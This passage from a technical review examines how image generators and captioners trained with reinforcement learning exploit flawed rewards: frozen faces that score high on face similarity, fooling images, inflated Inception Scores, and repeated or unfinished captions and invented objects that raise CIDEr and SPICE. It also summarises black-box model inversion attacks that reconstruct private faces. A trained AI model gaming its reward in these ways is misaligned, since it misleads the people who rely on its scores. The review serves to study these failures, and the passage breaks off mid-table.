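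None of these measurements shows any harm from SSIM, though the captioning results come closest. When Tang and colleagues removed the SSIM reward, the model's overall score for answering questions and describing images fell from 0.740 to 0.726, but its caption scores rose slightly at two of the three levels of damage. They suggest that too much emphasis on pixels may limit the richness of the descriptions. However, both rises were less than 0.01, and the caption score fell by a similar amount at the third level, so this could easily be noise.

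The absence of harm does not contradict the trade-off between accuracy and realism, because the model's restorations were still far from perfect after supervised training. Reinforcement learning then optimised SSIM only slightly, raising it by less than 0.02. The metric also suits this task unusually well, since counting the buses in a damaged photograph requires restoring the buses that were really there.

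## Why can a classifier or face recogniser be confident about the wrong image?

Quality scores measure how good an image looks or how close it is to another image. When the goal is for an image to show a particular thing or person, the obvious reward is the confidence of a classifier or face recogniser. These networks classify ordinary photographs very accurately, but their confidence is much less informative about images that a search or training run produced to raise it.

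### Computing confidence

A classifier computes one number, called a logit, for each label it knows. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $x$ is the image and $z_k$ is the logit for label $k$. The probabilities always add up to 1, so with $K$ labels, at least one must get a probability of $1/K$ or more, even if the image shows none of them. Suppose the labels are dog, cat and car. A photograph with logits of 5, 1 and 0 gets a 97.6% probability of "dog". A patch of static with logits of −3, −7 and −8 gets the same probability, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Object detectors, which some teams use to reward image generators, also choose among known labels.

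A face recogniser has to work on people who were not in its training data, so it has no fixed list of labels. It converts each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares two embeddings $a$ and $b$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Two faces count as the same person if the cosine similarity between their embeddings is above a threshold. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026), a study of how much image encoders reveal about identity, used thresholds of 0.105 and 0.111 for two common recognisers, ArcFace and AdaFace. These correspond to an angle of about 84 degrees between embeddings. Such low thresholds work because embeddings have many dimensions, and those of different people tend to be almost at right angles. A reward based on similarity favours an image that scores 0.75 over one that scores 0.65,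 but a threshold that separates real photographs of different people gives no reason to think the higher-scoring image is a better likeness.

Neither network checks whether the image is a believable picture. Confidence estimates $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of label $y$ given the image. Someone training a generator wants images that are likely among real pictures of $y$, and Bayes' rule relates the two:

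$$\log p(x\mid y)=\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(x)-\log p(y)$$

The last term is the same for every image. A confidence reward includes the first term but leaves out $\log p(x)$, which measures how plausible the image is regardless of its label.

### Thousands of tiny changes

Confidence can also jump without any visible change to the image. A colour image of 112 by 112 pixels, a common input size for face recognisers, has 37,632 values, each between 0 and 1. A simple classifier multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results to get $z$, and reports a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose the weights have an average absolute value of 0.05.

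Now raise every value that has a positive weight by 1/255, and lower every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. This is one step on the usual 8-bit scale, which is too small to see. Each change increases the total, so

$$\Delta z = 37{,}632\times\frac{0.05}{255}\approx 7.4$$

If the confidence was 1%, $z$ was −4.6. It is now 2.8, and the confidence is 94%.

The changes have this effect because they all push $z$ in the same direction. If each value moved up or down at random, most of the changes would cancel out. With weights of equal size, $z$ would typically move by only 0.04, and the confidence would stay at about 1%. The effect of coordinated changes grows with the number of values, while the effect of random changes grows with the square root of that number. Coordinated changes to an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with weights of the same size, would shift $z$ by 29.5.

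Working out which way to change every pixel normally requires the classifier's gradient, which ReFL uses but a policy gradient does not. Sampling alone is unlikely to find such a precise pattern, but it can more easily find other wrong images that the classifier is confident about.

### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used evolutionary search, without gradients, to find images that a classifier confidently mislabels. Their program changed an image at random and kept the new version if, for at least one label, the classifier gave it higher confidence than any earlier image. The main classifier was AlexNet, which had learned 1,000 labels from ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs.

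In one version, the program changed pixels independently, and the results looked like television static. After 20,000 rounds the median confidence was 22%, but the search had found images with at least 99% confidence for 45 labels. In the other version, a small network drew each image, which made symmetry and repetition more likely. The median confidence reached 88% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as for real photographs.

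Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures, but a person who didn't know the label would rarely have guessed it. Many of the pictures did contain some feature of the labelled object, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball" or a grid of buttons for "remote control". To raise confidence, the search needed only features that distinguish one label from the others. Repeating those features helped, and removing some of the copies often lowered the confidence slightly.

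Their explanation is that a classifier divides the space of possible images among its labels, while real photographs fill only a small part of each label's region. An image can be deep inside the "lion" region and still be far from any photograph of a lion. They also cite work by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who traced large regions of high confidence to the combination of roughly linear behaviour and many input values, as in the example above.

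Two attempts to prevent fooling had mixed results. When the search had to raise the average confidence of three classifiers with different designs, it still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 labels. Nguyen and colleagues also retrained classifiers with the fooling images added under an extra label. With ImageNet, this cut the median confidence of new fooling images from 88% to 12%. With handwritten digits, fifteen rounds of retraining made no difference. The retrained ImageNet classifier gave the extra label to 45 of 70 recognisable pictures drawn by the same kind of network as the fooling images, so it had partly learned to detect a drawing style.

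Since AlexNet, robustness research has made classifiers harder to fool with small changes, usually by adversarial training. The network learns from images altered to mislead it, as in the 2025 work on robust CLIP metrics. But this training normally covers changes only up to a chosen size, and a generator trained on a reward can change its images much more than that. Classifiers newer than AlexNet still make confident errors on optimised faces.

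### The Inception Score

A classifier can also be used to grade a generator's whole output. The Inception Score, once the most widely used measure of image generators, is based on a classifier called Inception that knows the 1,000 ImageNet labels. It is high if each image has one clear label and the labels vary across the set. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, show that its logarithm is a difference between two entropies, which measure uncertainty:

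$$\ln \mathrm{IS}=H(y)-H(y\mid x)$$

$H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the generated image, and $H(y\mid x)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing it. The score ranges from 1 to 1,000. A generator that could produce only one perfect picture for each label would still get 1,000.

Barratt and Sharma adjusted images along the classifier's gradient until each had a confident label, cycling through all the labels.

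| Images | Inception Score |
|---|---|
| Real photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures | 9.7 |
| Real photographs from ImageNet | 63.7 |
| Adjusted output of an image generator | 900 |
| Adjusted random noise | 986 |

The adjusted generator images looked no more natural than before. Real ImageNet photographs score far below the maximum, so a generator that reproduced them perfectly would score lower than adjusted noise.

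Barratt and Sharma also give a one-dimensional example in which the data come from two overlapping bell curves, one for each label. A generator scores best when its outputs lie infinitely far out on both sides, where the label is certain. It beats a generator that matches the real data exactly, because some real data lie in the overlap.

None of this required reinforcement learning. The score agreed well with people's ratings in its original tests, but Barratt and Sharma warn that using it to choose among models or training settings also optimises it, only more slowly. The score is also noisy, as two versions of the classifier with almost the same accuracy gave the same CIFAR-10 photographs scores of 9.7 and 10.9.

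### Rewarding a likeness

Rewards based on face recognisers have become common in image and video generation, where the usual complaint is that the generated person doesn't look like the one in the reference photograph. *UMO* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) rewarded similarity between face embeddings in pictures of several people. It matches generated faces to reference faces so that total similarity is as high as possible, then rewards similarity within each pair and penalises similarity between faces that don't belong together. Without the penalty, a generator could score fairly well by giving everyone a blend of the reference faces. Similarity rose for both image generators trained this way, and mix-ups between people became less common, though both measurements also relied on face embeddings.

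Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization*, show more clearly what can go wrong. Their starting model, Wan 2.2, turns a photograph into a video, and the face tends to drift away from the original as the person moves. The obvious reward is ArcFace similarity between each frame and the input photograph. This discourages drift, but also any change of expression. Shen and colleagues instead compared each generated frame $\hat x_i$ with every frame $x_j$ of a real video of the same person:

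$$R=\frac{1}{F'F}\sum_{i=1}^{F'}\sum_{j=1}^{F}\cos\big(\phi(\hat x_i),\phi(x_j)\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the recogniser, and $F'$ and $F$ are the numbers of generated and real frames. The face varies in angle and expression across the real frames, so copying a single frame earns less reward. The training also includes a KL penalty.

To measure reward hacking, they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, whether the face in each video was unnaturally frozen.

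| Training | Similarity to the input photograph | Videos with reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.578 | 7% |
| Comparison with all frames, no KL penalty | 0.754 | 58% |
| KL penalty, no comparison with all frames | 0.739 | 52% |
| Both | 0.694 | 10% |
| Both, with the penalty ten times as heavy relative to the reward | 0.637 | 9% |

The two versions with the highest similarity had by far the most frozen faces. A video that only repeated the input photograph would score 1, so the videos with the highest similarity scores aren't the best ones. The hacking rate is also an automatic score, but Shen and colleagues ran a study with 96 volunteers as well. For identity, the volunteers preferred the version with both safeguards to the starting model. They rated the two about equally on visual quality, match with the prompt and amount of motion. A reward from a recogniser can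 therefore produce a real improvement.

Shen and colleagues also checked similarity with a second recogniser, CurricularFace. Similarity rose from 0.581 to 0.699, almost exactly as it had with ArcFace, which suggests that the gain did not depend on peculiarities of ArcFace. But a second recogniser would do little to detect frozen faces, because a frozen face does belong to the right person.

Most of these results come from passing the recogniser's gradient to the generator, as in ReFL. Shen and colleagues also tried GRPO, but it raised similarity only to 0.633. They attribute this to a lack of variety among the videos sampled for each prompt, which made comparisons within a group uninformative. They do not report a hacking rate for GRPO.

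*Reinforcement-Guided Synthetic Data Generation for Privacy-Sensitive Identity Recognition* (2026) combines a reward for identity similarity with rewards for diversity and for coverage of the real data's variety. The similarity reward compares each image with the centre of that person's embeddings. If this were the only reward, the generator would score highest by producing the same typical picture every time.

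### When similarity and likeness disagree

Embeddings are useful in face restoration because other metrics are poor at detecting a change of identity. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAFR* that pixel error and LPIPS are almost the same for a restoration that preserves the person's identity and one that changes it. They therefore add two losses, one comparing embeddings from a general image encoder and one comparing the 3D shape of the faces. They avoid taking identity features from the damaged photograph because these are unreliable when the damage is severe. A reward for similarity to the damaged input would have the same problem.

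A face recogniser's embedding responds to more than the person's identity, and it can miss differences that people notice. *Meta-LoRA* (2025) reports that a generated face gets a higher similarity score if it copies the pose or gaze of the reference photograph, so it measures similarity to other photographs of the same person instead. *AnyPhoto* (2026) addresses the same problem in group pictures. Pasting in the reference face gives the best possible similarity to the reference, even if the prompt asks for a different expression, so *AnyPhoto* mainly relies on similarity to a separate real photograph that shows the desired result.

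A good likeness can also get a low score, since two real photographs of the same person may differ in lighting, pose and age. *MYSTIQUE* (Cheng, Hyde and colleagues, 2026) replaces the person in an image with someone else while keeping the expression, lighting and scene. In its tests, real photographs of the target person had an average ArcFace similarity of 0.677, and the system's results had 0.601. Raters also compared these results with those of eight other systems and chose the one that looked more like the target.

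| System | ArcFace similarity | Judgements in favour of *MYSTIQUE* |
|---|---|---|
| InSwapper | 0.715 | 98% |
| DreamID-V | 0.550 | 79% |
| GHOST | 0.548 | 99% |
| HifiFace | 0.528 | 100% |
| Face-Adapter | 0.501 | 73% |
| SimSwap | 0.500 | 97% |
| BlendFace | 0.487 | 92% |
| FaceDancer | 0.394 | 81% |

InSwapper scored higher on similarity than real photographs of the person, yet raters almost never preferred its results. FaceDancer had the lowest similarity score, but raters preferred its results much more often. Across the eight systems, the rank correlation between similarity and rater preference is −0.29. Eight systems are too few to establish a negative relationship, but there is no sign of the strong positive correlation that a good reward would have.

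Part of the explanation is that InSwapper and several other systems start from a recogniser's embedding of the target and repaint the inner part of the face. The result can match the embedding very closely while keeping the other person's jawline. Cheng, Hyde and colleagues note that recognisers can give high scores to faces with the wrong mouth or lower face, and that hairstyle and hair colour affect the scores. They don't rank similarity scores higher than a real photograph's. The real photograph's score would also be a sensible warning point for a reward, since a generated face can hardly look more like someone than that person's own photographs do.

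The developers ran this study themselves, and none of the systems in it used reinforcement learning. *MYSTIQUE* also used AdaFace similarity to train its identity encoder, alongside losses for reconstructing the whole face, so the study is not evidence against every use of recognisers in training.

Face recognisers may also be insensitive to the blemishes and exaggerated features that Wu and colleagues found in faces restored with a learned reward model, because a good recogniser has to identify people despite changes in skin or make-up.

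### Faces reconstructed from a classifier's confidence

Privacy researchers have studied whether someone who can query a face classifier could recover the appearance of people in its training data, using only the classifier's confidence as a guide to what they look like. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2023) trained a reinforcement learning agent to search the faces that an image generator can produce. The generator had learned from photographs of other people, and the reward increased with the classifier's confidence that a face was the target person's.

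A high reward doesn't show that the face is right, so Han and colleagues checked the reconstructions with a second classifier trained on the same people. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, it assigned between 66% and 80% of them to the correct person, depending on which classifier provided the reward. On two smaller datasets, the figures were 42% and 48%.

On the smaller datasets, accuracy measured by the held-out second classifier rose quickly, levelled off and then fell as training continued. This is the over-optimisation curve again, and Han and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting. On CelebA, accuracy was still level when training ended. Han and colleagues also show example pictures, because the second classifier may not fully represent human judgement.

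*Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) tested how reliable such a second classifier is. The researchers took reconstructions from 27 experimental set-ups and asked Gemini 2.0 whether each one showed the same individual as several real photographs. In an earlier check on pairs of real photographs from one dataset, Gemini recognised 94% of the matching pairs and wrongly accepted 4% of the others. The table gives five of the set-ups.

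| Images to reconstruct | Generator's training images | Accepted by second classifier | Accepted by Gemini | Second classifier's acceptance of images that Gemini rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (FaceScrub) | Ordinary portraits | 91% | 28% | 90% |
| Faces (FaceScrub) | Faces in works of art | 73% | 2% | 72% |
| Faces (CelebA) | Other celebrities | 99% | 74% | 99% |
| Faces (CelebA), different method | Other celebrities | 73% | 70% | 70% |
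| Dog breeds | Animal faces | 82% | 75% | 61% |

In the fourth row, the second classifier's decisions had very little to do with whether Gemini could detect the person, even though the two overall rates almost agree. The classifier accepted 75% of the images that Gemini accepted and 70% of those that Gemini rejected. Across the set-ups in the main comparison, it accepted between 41% and 99% of the images that Gemini rejected.

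Ho and colleagues tested whether the second classifier was too lenient by using real photographs of unrelated people, each with a randomly assigned name from the dataset. One classifier accepted 0.9% of these, compared with 89% of the reconstructions that Gemini had rejected. It rejected almost all ordinary wrong faces and failed specifically on faces that a search had optimised. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs for the same task tend to learn similar features, including misleading ones, so a search that exploits the first classifier's errors often exploits the second's as well.

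The classifiers might instead be detecting real traces of the person that Gemini misses. To test Gemini against people, Ho and colleagues had four participants label each of 300 reconstructions and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. The second classifier accepted 44% of the images that people rejected, while Gemini accepted 15% or 23%, depending on which of the paper's two comparisons is used. The 44% figure is the better estimate of how often the classifier is wrong, though it comes from a small sample. It is lower than nearly all the rates measured against Gemini, but still far too high for a test of success.

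Ho and colleagues did not test Han and colleagues' method, so we can't tell how many of the 66% to 80% that Han and colleagues counted as successes were false. But Ho and colleagues' results make those figures unreliable as measures of how many reconstructions look like the right person.

### How far realism and independent checks help

The standard reply is that nobody needs to use raw confidence on its own. A penalty for moving away from the starting model can supply the missing $\log p(x)$. If the reward is $\log p(y\mid x)$ and the KL penalty has weight $\beta$, the best policy is

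$$\pi^*(x)\propto \pi_0(x)\,p(y\mid x)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. If $\beta=1$ and the starting model matches the distribution of real images, this is exactly $p(x\mid y)$, the distribution one wanted.

The penalty's weight, $\beta$, matters a great deal. Suppose a classifier is 90% confident in an ordinary picture of a dog and 99.99% confident in a fooling image, and the starting model produces the ordinary picture a million times as often. With $\beta=1$, the ordinary picture is still about 900,000 times as likely after training. With $\beta=0.01$ it is 27 times as likely, and with $\beta=0.005$ the fooling image is about 1,400 times as likely as the ordinary one. Shen and colleagues' video results show a similar pattern. Without the penalty, 58% of videos were hacked, and a penalty that was too heavy lost much of the gain in similarity.

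The searches that reconstructed faces could choose only from an image generator's output, which rules out static and repeated fragments. The classifier could still be confident about a believable face that belonged to someone else. A realism constraint can't correct that, because the error is in $p(y\mid x)$ itself.

Using several recognisers helps if they make different errors. Ho and colleagues have indirect evidence for this from four classifiers modified to protect their training data, using three modifications developed by their own group. When the search targeted an ordinary classifier, a second classifier accepted 83% of the images that Gemini rejected, compared with 15% to 41% when the search targeted the modified versions. Ho and colleagues suggest that the modified classifiers had less in common with the second one, so errors transferred less easily between them. A second recogniser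 with different training data and a different task should be a better check than a near copy of the first.

The evidence is strongest for direct searches and for methods that follow the classifier's gradient. Fewer experiments use a policy gradient to train an image generator on a recogniser's score, and Shen and colleagues' GRPO run raised similarity only about half as much as their main method did. Sampling may make extreme errors harder to reach, or it may only take longer to reach them.

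## What goes wrong when a captioner is rewarded for matching human captions?

The scores that researchers first used to train captioners compare the machine's caption only with captions that people wrote and, unlike a classifier, do not take the picture as input. Several groups trained captioners on these scores between 2016 and 2018. Those captioners were small by current standards and wrote much worse captions than today's vision-language models, but their failures are unusually easy to inspect because anyone can read a caption and see what is wrong with it.

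### How CIDEr measures overlap

The CIDEr metric is meant to measure how closely a caption resembles what most people would write. This differs from how much people like the caption, and *CIDEr* notes that "what humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like".

The program first reduces words to their roots, so that "fishes" and "fishing" both become "fish". It then lists every sequence of one to four consecutive words in the caption and in each reference caption. Each sequence $k$ gets a weight

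$$g_k=h_k\log\frac{N}{N_k}$$

where $h_k$ is the number of times it occurs in the caption, $N$ is the number of images in the dataset and $N_k$ is the number of images whose references contain it. The word "a" appears in the references for nearly every image, so its weight is close to zero. A sequence that turns up for one image in ten gets a weight of 2.3 per occurrence, and one that turns up for one image in a thousand gets 6.9.

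For each sequence length $n$, the weights form a vector. The program takes the cosine between the caption's vector and that of each of the $m$ references, then averages over the references and over the four lengths:

$$\mathrm{CIDEr}(c)=\frac14\sum_{n=1}^{4}\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(g^n(c),\,g^n(s_j)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the caption and $s_j$ is a reference.

CIDEr's designers expected people to game the metric, so they put a modified version, CIDEr-D, on the COCO evaluation server. CIDEr-D keeps word endings, so the wrong form of a verb no longer matches, and it gives no extra credit for repeating a sequence of words more often than the reference does. It also multiplies the score for each comparison by $e^{-(\Delta l)^2/72}$, where $\Delta l$ is the difference in length between the caption and the reference. A difference of three words lowers the score by 12%, and a difference of six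 lowers it by 39%.

CIDEr-D multiplies its similarity measure by 10, and papers usually report 100 times the result. A caption identical to every reference would score 1,000, and a score of 100 means an average similarity of 0.1. People describe the same picture in very different words, so even an excellent caption matches most references poorly.

### SPICE and the repeated bus

Shared word sequences can be a poor guide to shared meaning. *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of "a young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "a giraffe standing on top of a green field", which share a five-word sequence. Two other captions in the paper describe the same pot of vegetables but have no words in common.

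SPICE compares propositions instead. A parser breaks each caption into objects, attributes and relations. The tennis caption contains six propositions: there is a girl, she is young, she is standing, there is a court, it is a tennis court, and the girl is on top of it. The program merges the propositions from all the references into one set and treats synonyms as equal. If the caption has $C$ propositions, the references have $R$, and $M$ of them match, then

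$$\mathrm{SPICE}=\frac{2M}{C+R}$$

This is the usual F-score, which combines the share of the caption's propositions that match the references with the share of the references' propositions that the caption covers.

Anderson and colleagues compared metric scores for the 15 entries in the 2015 COCO challenge, and for human captions, with the percentage of captions in each set that people judged at least as good as a human one. The correlation was 0.88 for SPICE, 0.53 for METEOR and 0.43 for CIDEr, so SPICE looked like a much better reward than CIDEr. But Anderson and colleagues also warned that SPICE ignores fluency, so a captioner could game it by listing objects, attributes and relations without regard to grammar.

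Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, trained a captioner on SPICE alone. They estimated how much credit each word deserved by completing the unfinished caption several times at random and averaging the scores of the completions. The captioner wrote long, repetitive sentences. It described a fire engine as a double-decker bus and went on "with a bus on the street in front of a bus on", where it reached the 30-word limit.

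The formula accounts for both the repetition and the length. SPICE counts a repeated proposition only once, so mentioning the bus again costs nothing. A new proposition with probability $p$ of matching raises the expected score whenever

$$p>\frac{M}{C+R}$$

and the right-hand side is half the current score. Captioners of that period typically scored about 0.2 on SPICE, so it paid to add any detail with more than a 10% chance of being in the references. A person describing a photograph would leave out most details they were only 10% sure of.

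Liu and colleagues proposed two tests for a captioning metric. Captions that people consider good should get high scores, and people should consider high-scoring captions good. They concluded that SPICE passed only the first test. Its correlation of 0.88 could not have revealed the failure, because nobody had trained the 2015 challenge entries on SPICE, and those entries presumably contained few captions like the one about the bus.

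Liu and colleagues' solution was SPIDEr, which adds SPICE and CIDEr with equal weight. CIDEr penalises repetitive captions because they match few of the longer word sequences in the references. Its values were about five times as large as SPICE's, so it probably influenced training more than "equal weight" suggests. Liu and colleagues argued that SPIDEr automatically passes the first test because both of its parts do, but this is doubtful for CIDEr, which had ranked human captions eighth in the 2015 challenge.

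The human ratings are better evidence for SPIDEr. Liu and colleagues had three raters grade each caption for 492 test images as "bad", "okay", "good" or "excellent". After ordinary training, 38% of the captions were rated "okay" or better. The percentage was significantly higher after training on either SPIDEr or a weighted mixture of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE. SPIDEr beat the mixture by 4 percentage points, although the mixture scored higher on every standard metric, including CIDEr (101.3 against 100.0).

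Both rewards were flawed proxies, but training on either one still improved the captions, according to human raters. The raters judged 87% of human captions to be not bad, so there was plenty of room for improvement. They did not grade the captioner trained on SPICE alone. Liu and colleagues write that they told raters to consider fluency as well as content, but the definitions of the four grades cover only content, so the ratings may not reflect grammar much.

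### Self-critical training and unfinished captions

Rennie and colleagues' self-critical training, also from 2016, uses the score of the model's own greedy caption, which takes the most likely word at each step, as its baseline. The choice of baseline made a fairly small difference. With the same captioner and CIDEr-D as the reward, Rennie and colleagues got an average CIDEr of 113.8 with self-critical training, 113.2 with a second network predicting the baseline, and 110.4 with plain REINFORCE. Their record of 114.7 on the COCO server came from an ensemble of four captioners.

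Rennie and colleagues describe in an appendix a problem they had to solve first. In early runs, much of the gain in CIDEr came from fragments such as "with a" and "and a", despite the length penalty and the limit on repeated sequences. To see why, suppose the only reference is "a man riding a wave on a surfboard". To keep the arithmetic simple, the single word "a" has zero weight and all other sequences have equal weight. The last column is the average cosine multiplied by the length penalty.

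| Caption | Sequences of one to four words | Found in the reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a man riding a wave | 14 | 14 | 0.63 |
| a man riding a wave on a | 22 | 22 | 0.89 |
| a man riding a wave on a board | 26 | 22 | 0.82 |
| a man riding a wave on a surfboard | 26 | 26 | 1.00 |

Adding "on a" creates eight new word sequences, all of which match the human captions. Adding the final noun creates four more, which match only if the noun is right. A caption with the wrong noun scores lower than one that stops at "a", so stopping there gives the higher expected score unless the captioner has at least a 40% chance of choosing the right noun.

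The greedy baseline can then make the habit persist. If the greedy caption is "a man riding a wave", a sampled caption that adds "on a" scores 0.26 higher, so training makes the fragment more likely. Once the greedy caption ends in "on a", a sampled caption that completes the phrase with "board" scores 0.07 lower, so training makes that ending less likely.

Rennie and colleagues fixed this by counting the end-of-sentence marker as a word in both the caption and the references. The fragment then contains sequences that are not in the reference, such as "on a" followed by the marker. In the example, this lowers the fragment's score from 0.89 to 0.79, so finishing the sentence is justified when the chance of a correct noun is at least 21%, down from 40%. The effect is stronger with CIDEr's real weights, because they are higher for rare sequences and hardly any human caption ends in "a".

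Rennie and colleagues report that the change completely solved the problem. *Consensus-based Sequence Training for Video Captioning* (2017) describes the same failure in video captions, such as "a woman is talking to a", and the same fix prevented most of it.

The problem returned in Guo and colleagues' 2018 experiments, probably because their scoring left out the marker. After self-critical training, 46.4% of captions from their basic model ended in phrases such as "with a" or "on a", as did 43.7% of those from a model with attention, which can weight different parts of the image as it writes each word. To see how much these endings contributed to the scores, Guo and colleagues removed them and rescored the captions.

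| Basic model | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.8 | 28.0 | 24.2 |
| Self-critical training | 101.8 | 31.2 | 24.6 |
| Self-critical training, endings removed | 96.1 | 30.3 | 23.9 |

Reinforcement learning raised CIDEr by 12.0 points, and removing the fragmentary endings lowered it by 5.7, so about half of the gain seems to have come from fragments. The rest of the gain remained, so training had also improved the match in the other parts of the captions. METEOR ended up slightly below its starting value. These comparisons put the trimmed captions at a slight disadvantage, because CIDEr-D penalises captions that are shorter than the references.

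Guo and colleagues eliminated the bad endings by restricting which words the captioner could sample. They collected the three-word or four-word sequences that occurred at least five times in the training captions. During training, the captioner could choose a word only if it formed one of these sequences with the words before it. This cut the average number of choices from more than 9,000 to 56.

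Ten volunteers compared the restricted and unrestricted versions of the attention model on 200 images. They preferred the restricted version 400 times and the unrestricted version 251 times, and rated the two about equal 349 times. The unrestricted version still ranked higher on the public COCO server, with a CIDEr of 109.3 against 104.7, even though 72.7% of its captions there had bad endings.

The vote doesn't isolate the effect of the endings, because Guo and colleagues had also changed the training to sample ten captions per image and learn only from the best one. Volunteers still preferred the unrestricted version in a quarter of the comparisons, even though so many of its captions were unfinished. An unfinished caption that names the right things may still be more useful than a complete one that doesn't.

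Captions could score highly without the fragments. When Guo and colleagues replaced the list of sequences with a small neural language model, no captions had bad endings, and CIDEr on their own test images was 105.9, compared with 105.7 for the unrestricted captioner.

### Objects that are not there

A fluent, complete caption can still mention a bench that isn't in the picture. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced a measure of this called CHAIR. It covers 80 kinds of object that the COCO dataset labels. An object counts as present if it is among the image's labels or if any reference caption mentions it. One version of CHAIR is the percentage of captions that name at least one absent object:

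$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions naming an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

The other version is the percentage of all object mentions that refer to absent objects.

Rohrbach and colleagues compared five captioners after ordinary training and after self-critical training on CIDEr. The first two in the table receive only a summary of the whole image. The other three use attention, and TopDown-BB applies it to regions that an object detector selects.

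| Captioner | CIDEr, ordinary | CIDEr, self-critical | Captions with an absent object, ordinary | Captions with an absent object, self-critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

CIDEr rose for every captioner, while hallucination rose for three, stayed the same for one and fell for one. TopDown had the largest increase in both CIDEr and hallucination. The percentage of its object mentions that were wrong also rose, from 6.1% to 8.8%, so the increase did not come simply from mentioning more objects.

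The surfing example suggests why training on CIDEr would encourage a captioner to name absent objects. "A man riding a wave on a board" scored 0.82, while the shorter "a man riding a wave" scored 0.63. An absent object's name usually earns no credit, because CHAIR counts an object as absent only if no reference mentions it. But the words leading up to the name earn credit even if the name is wrong, and on other images the same guess will be right.

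In an example from Rohrbach and colleagues, the correct caption "A woman is talking on a cell phone" has a CIDEr score of 54, while another system's caption that also seats her on a non-existent bench scores 87. SPICE also gives the bench caption a higher score, while METEOR scores the correct caption slightly higher. Across captioners, objects missing from the image tended to come late in the caption, at about the sixth word of nine, and were most often furniture. The dining table was the most common, frequently after words such as "sitting" or "on top of".

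Rohrbach and colleagues don't explain why FC improved. It had started with one of the highest hallucination rates, so perhaps learning to match the references better also corrected some of its many mistakes. TopDown was already fairly accurate, so it had less to gain in this way.

The method of choosing the final caption also affects how often captions mention absent objects. The table's figures come from beam search, which keeps several partial captions at each step and picks the likeliest complete one. After self-critical training, Att2In mentioned an absent object in 12.2% of captions with beam search and 10.8% with greedy decoding. The greedy figure is no higher than the beam search figure after ordinary training.

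Beam search cannot be the whole explanation, though. Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021), in *Let there be a clock on the beach*, did not use it, and self-critical training still raised hallucination from 10.1% to 11.9% for one captioner and from 9.1% to 9.6% for another. When they also gave the captioners a list of detected objects, self-critical training reduced the first captioner's hallucination rate from 6.4% to 5.9%, while CIDEr rose from 112.7 to 124.7. The second captioner's hallucination rate still rose, from 7.1% to 7.8%. A CIDEr reward therefore doesn't always increase hallucination, and a captioner with better information about the picture may have less need to guess.

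Rohrbach and colleagues also tested a captioner trained adversarially, to write captions that a second network could not tell from human ones. It scored 79.3 on CIDEr, compared with 100.4 for the ordinarily trained version, but only 8.2% of its captions mentioned an absent object, compared with 10.7%. The two versions had comparable quality in an earlier human evaluation that the paper cites. Anyone choosing between them by CIDEr would have rejected the one that mentioned absent objects less often.

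Repetition, unfinished sentences and invented objects all come from rewards that check neither grammar nor truth directly. Grammar is easier to check because the errors are in the text, and an end marker or a language model can detect many of them. Truth is harder to check because the reference captions contain only what a few people chose to mention. A program that only compares captions cannot distinguish an invented bench from a real one that nobody mentioned. That requires information about the image, which is one reason researchers turned to CLIP and judge models as rewards.

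### Overlap scores in 2026

According to *LineupRL* (2026), self-critical training made metrics such as CIDEr standard rewards for captioning, and researchers have since used human feedback, similarity scores from CLIP-like models, language-model judges, and tests of whether a caption helps with another task. Overlap with human captions now serves mostly as a baseline or as one of several evaluation measures. For example, *Clinically Structured Surrogate Rewards for Post-SFT Medical Image Captioning* (2026) reports that the official relevance score in a 2026 medical captioning contest includes ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, and three learned measures.

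Some new systems still train on overlap with human captions. *MGRL-RSCC* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses self-critical training for a captioner that describes changes between two satellite images. It rewards BLEU and CIDEr scores, but adds rewards for recognising whether anything changed and for getting the details right. A caption that misses a real change gets a larger penalty than one that invents a change. The method removes the end marker before scoring, which led to unfinished captions in earlier work. However, it also continues ordinary training alongside reinforcement learning, which probably discourages fragments.

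The overlap rewards alone raised CIDEr from 136.3 to 138.1, and the full set of rewards raised it to 139.8. Like the overlap rewards, the additional rewards compare the caption only with the reference captions. Wang and colleagues measure success with BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE and CIDEr, so their results don't show how often the descriptions are true.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *READ More than What You See*, found a new version of the old problem in audio description, which narrates films for blind and low-vision audiences. They train with GRPO, and their main reward is ROUGE overlap with a human description. Their table includes an "action" score for how well a description captures what the characters do.

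| Training | CIDEr | Action score |
|---|---|---|
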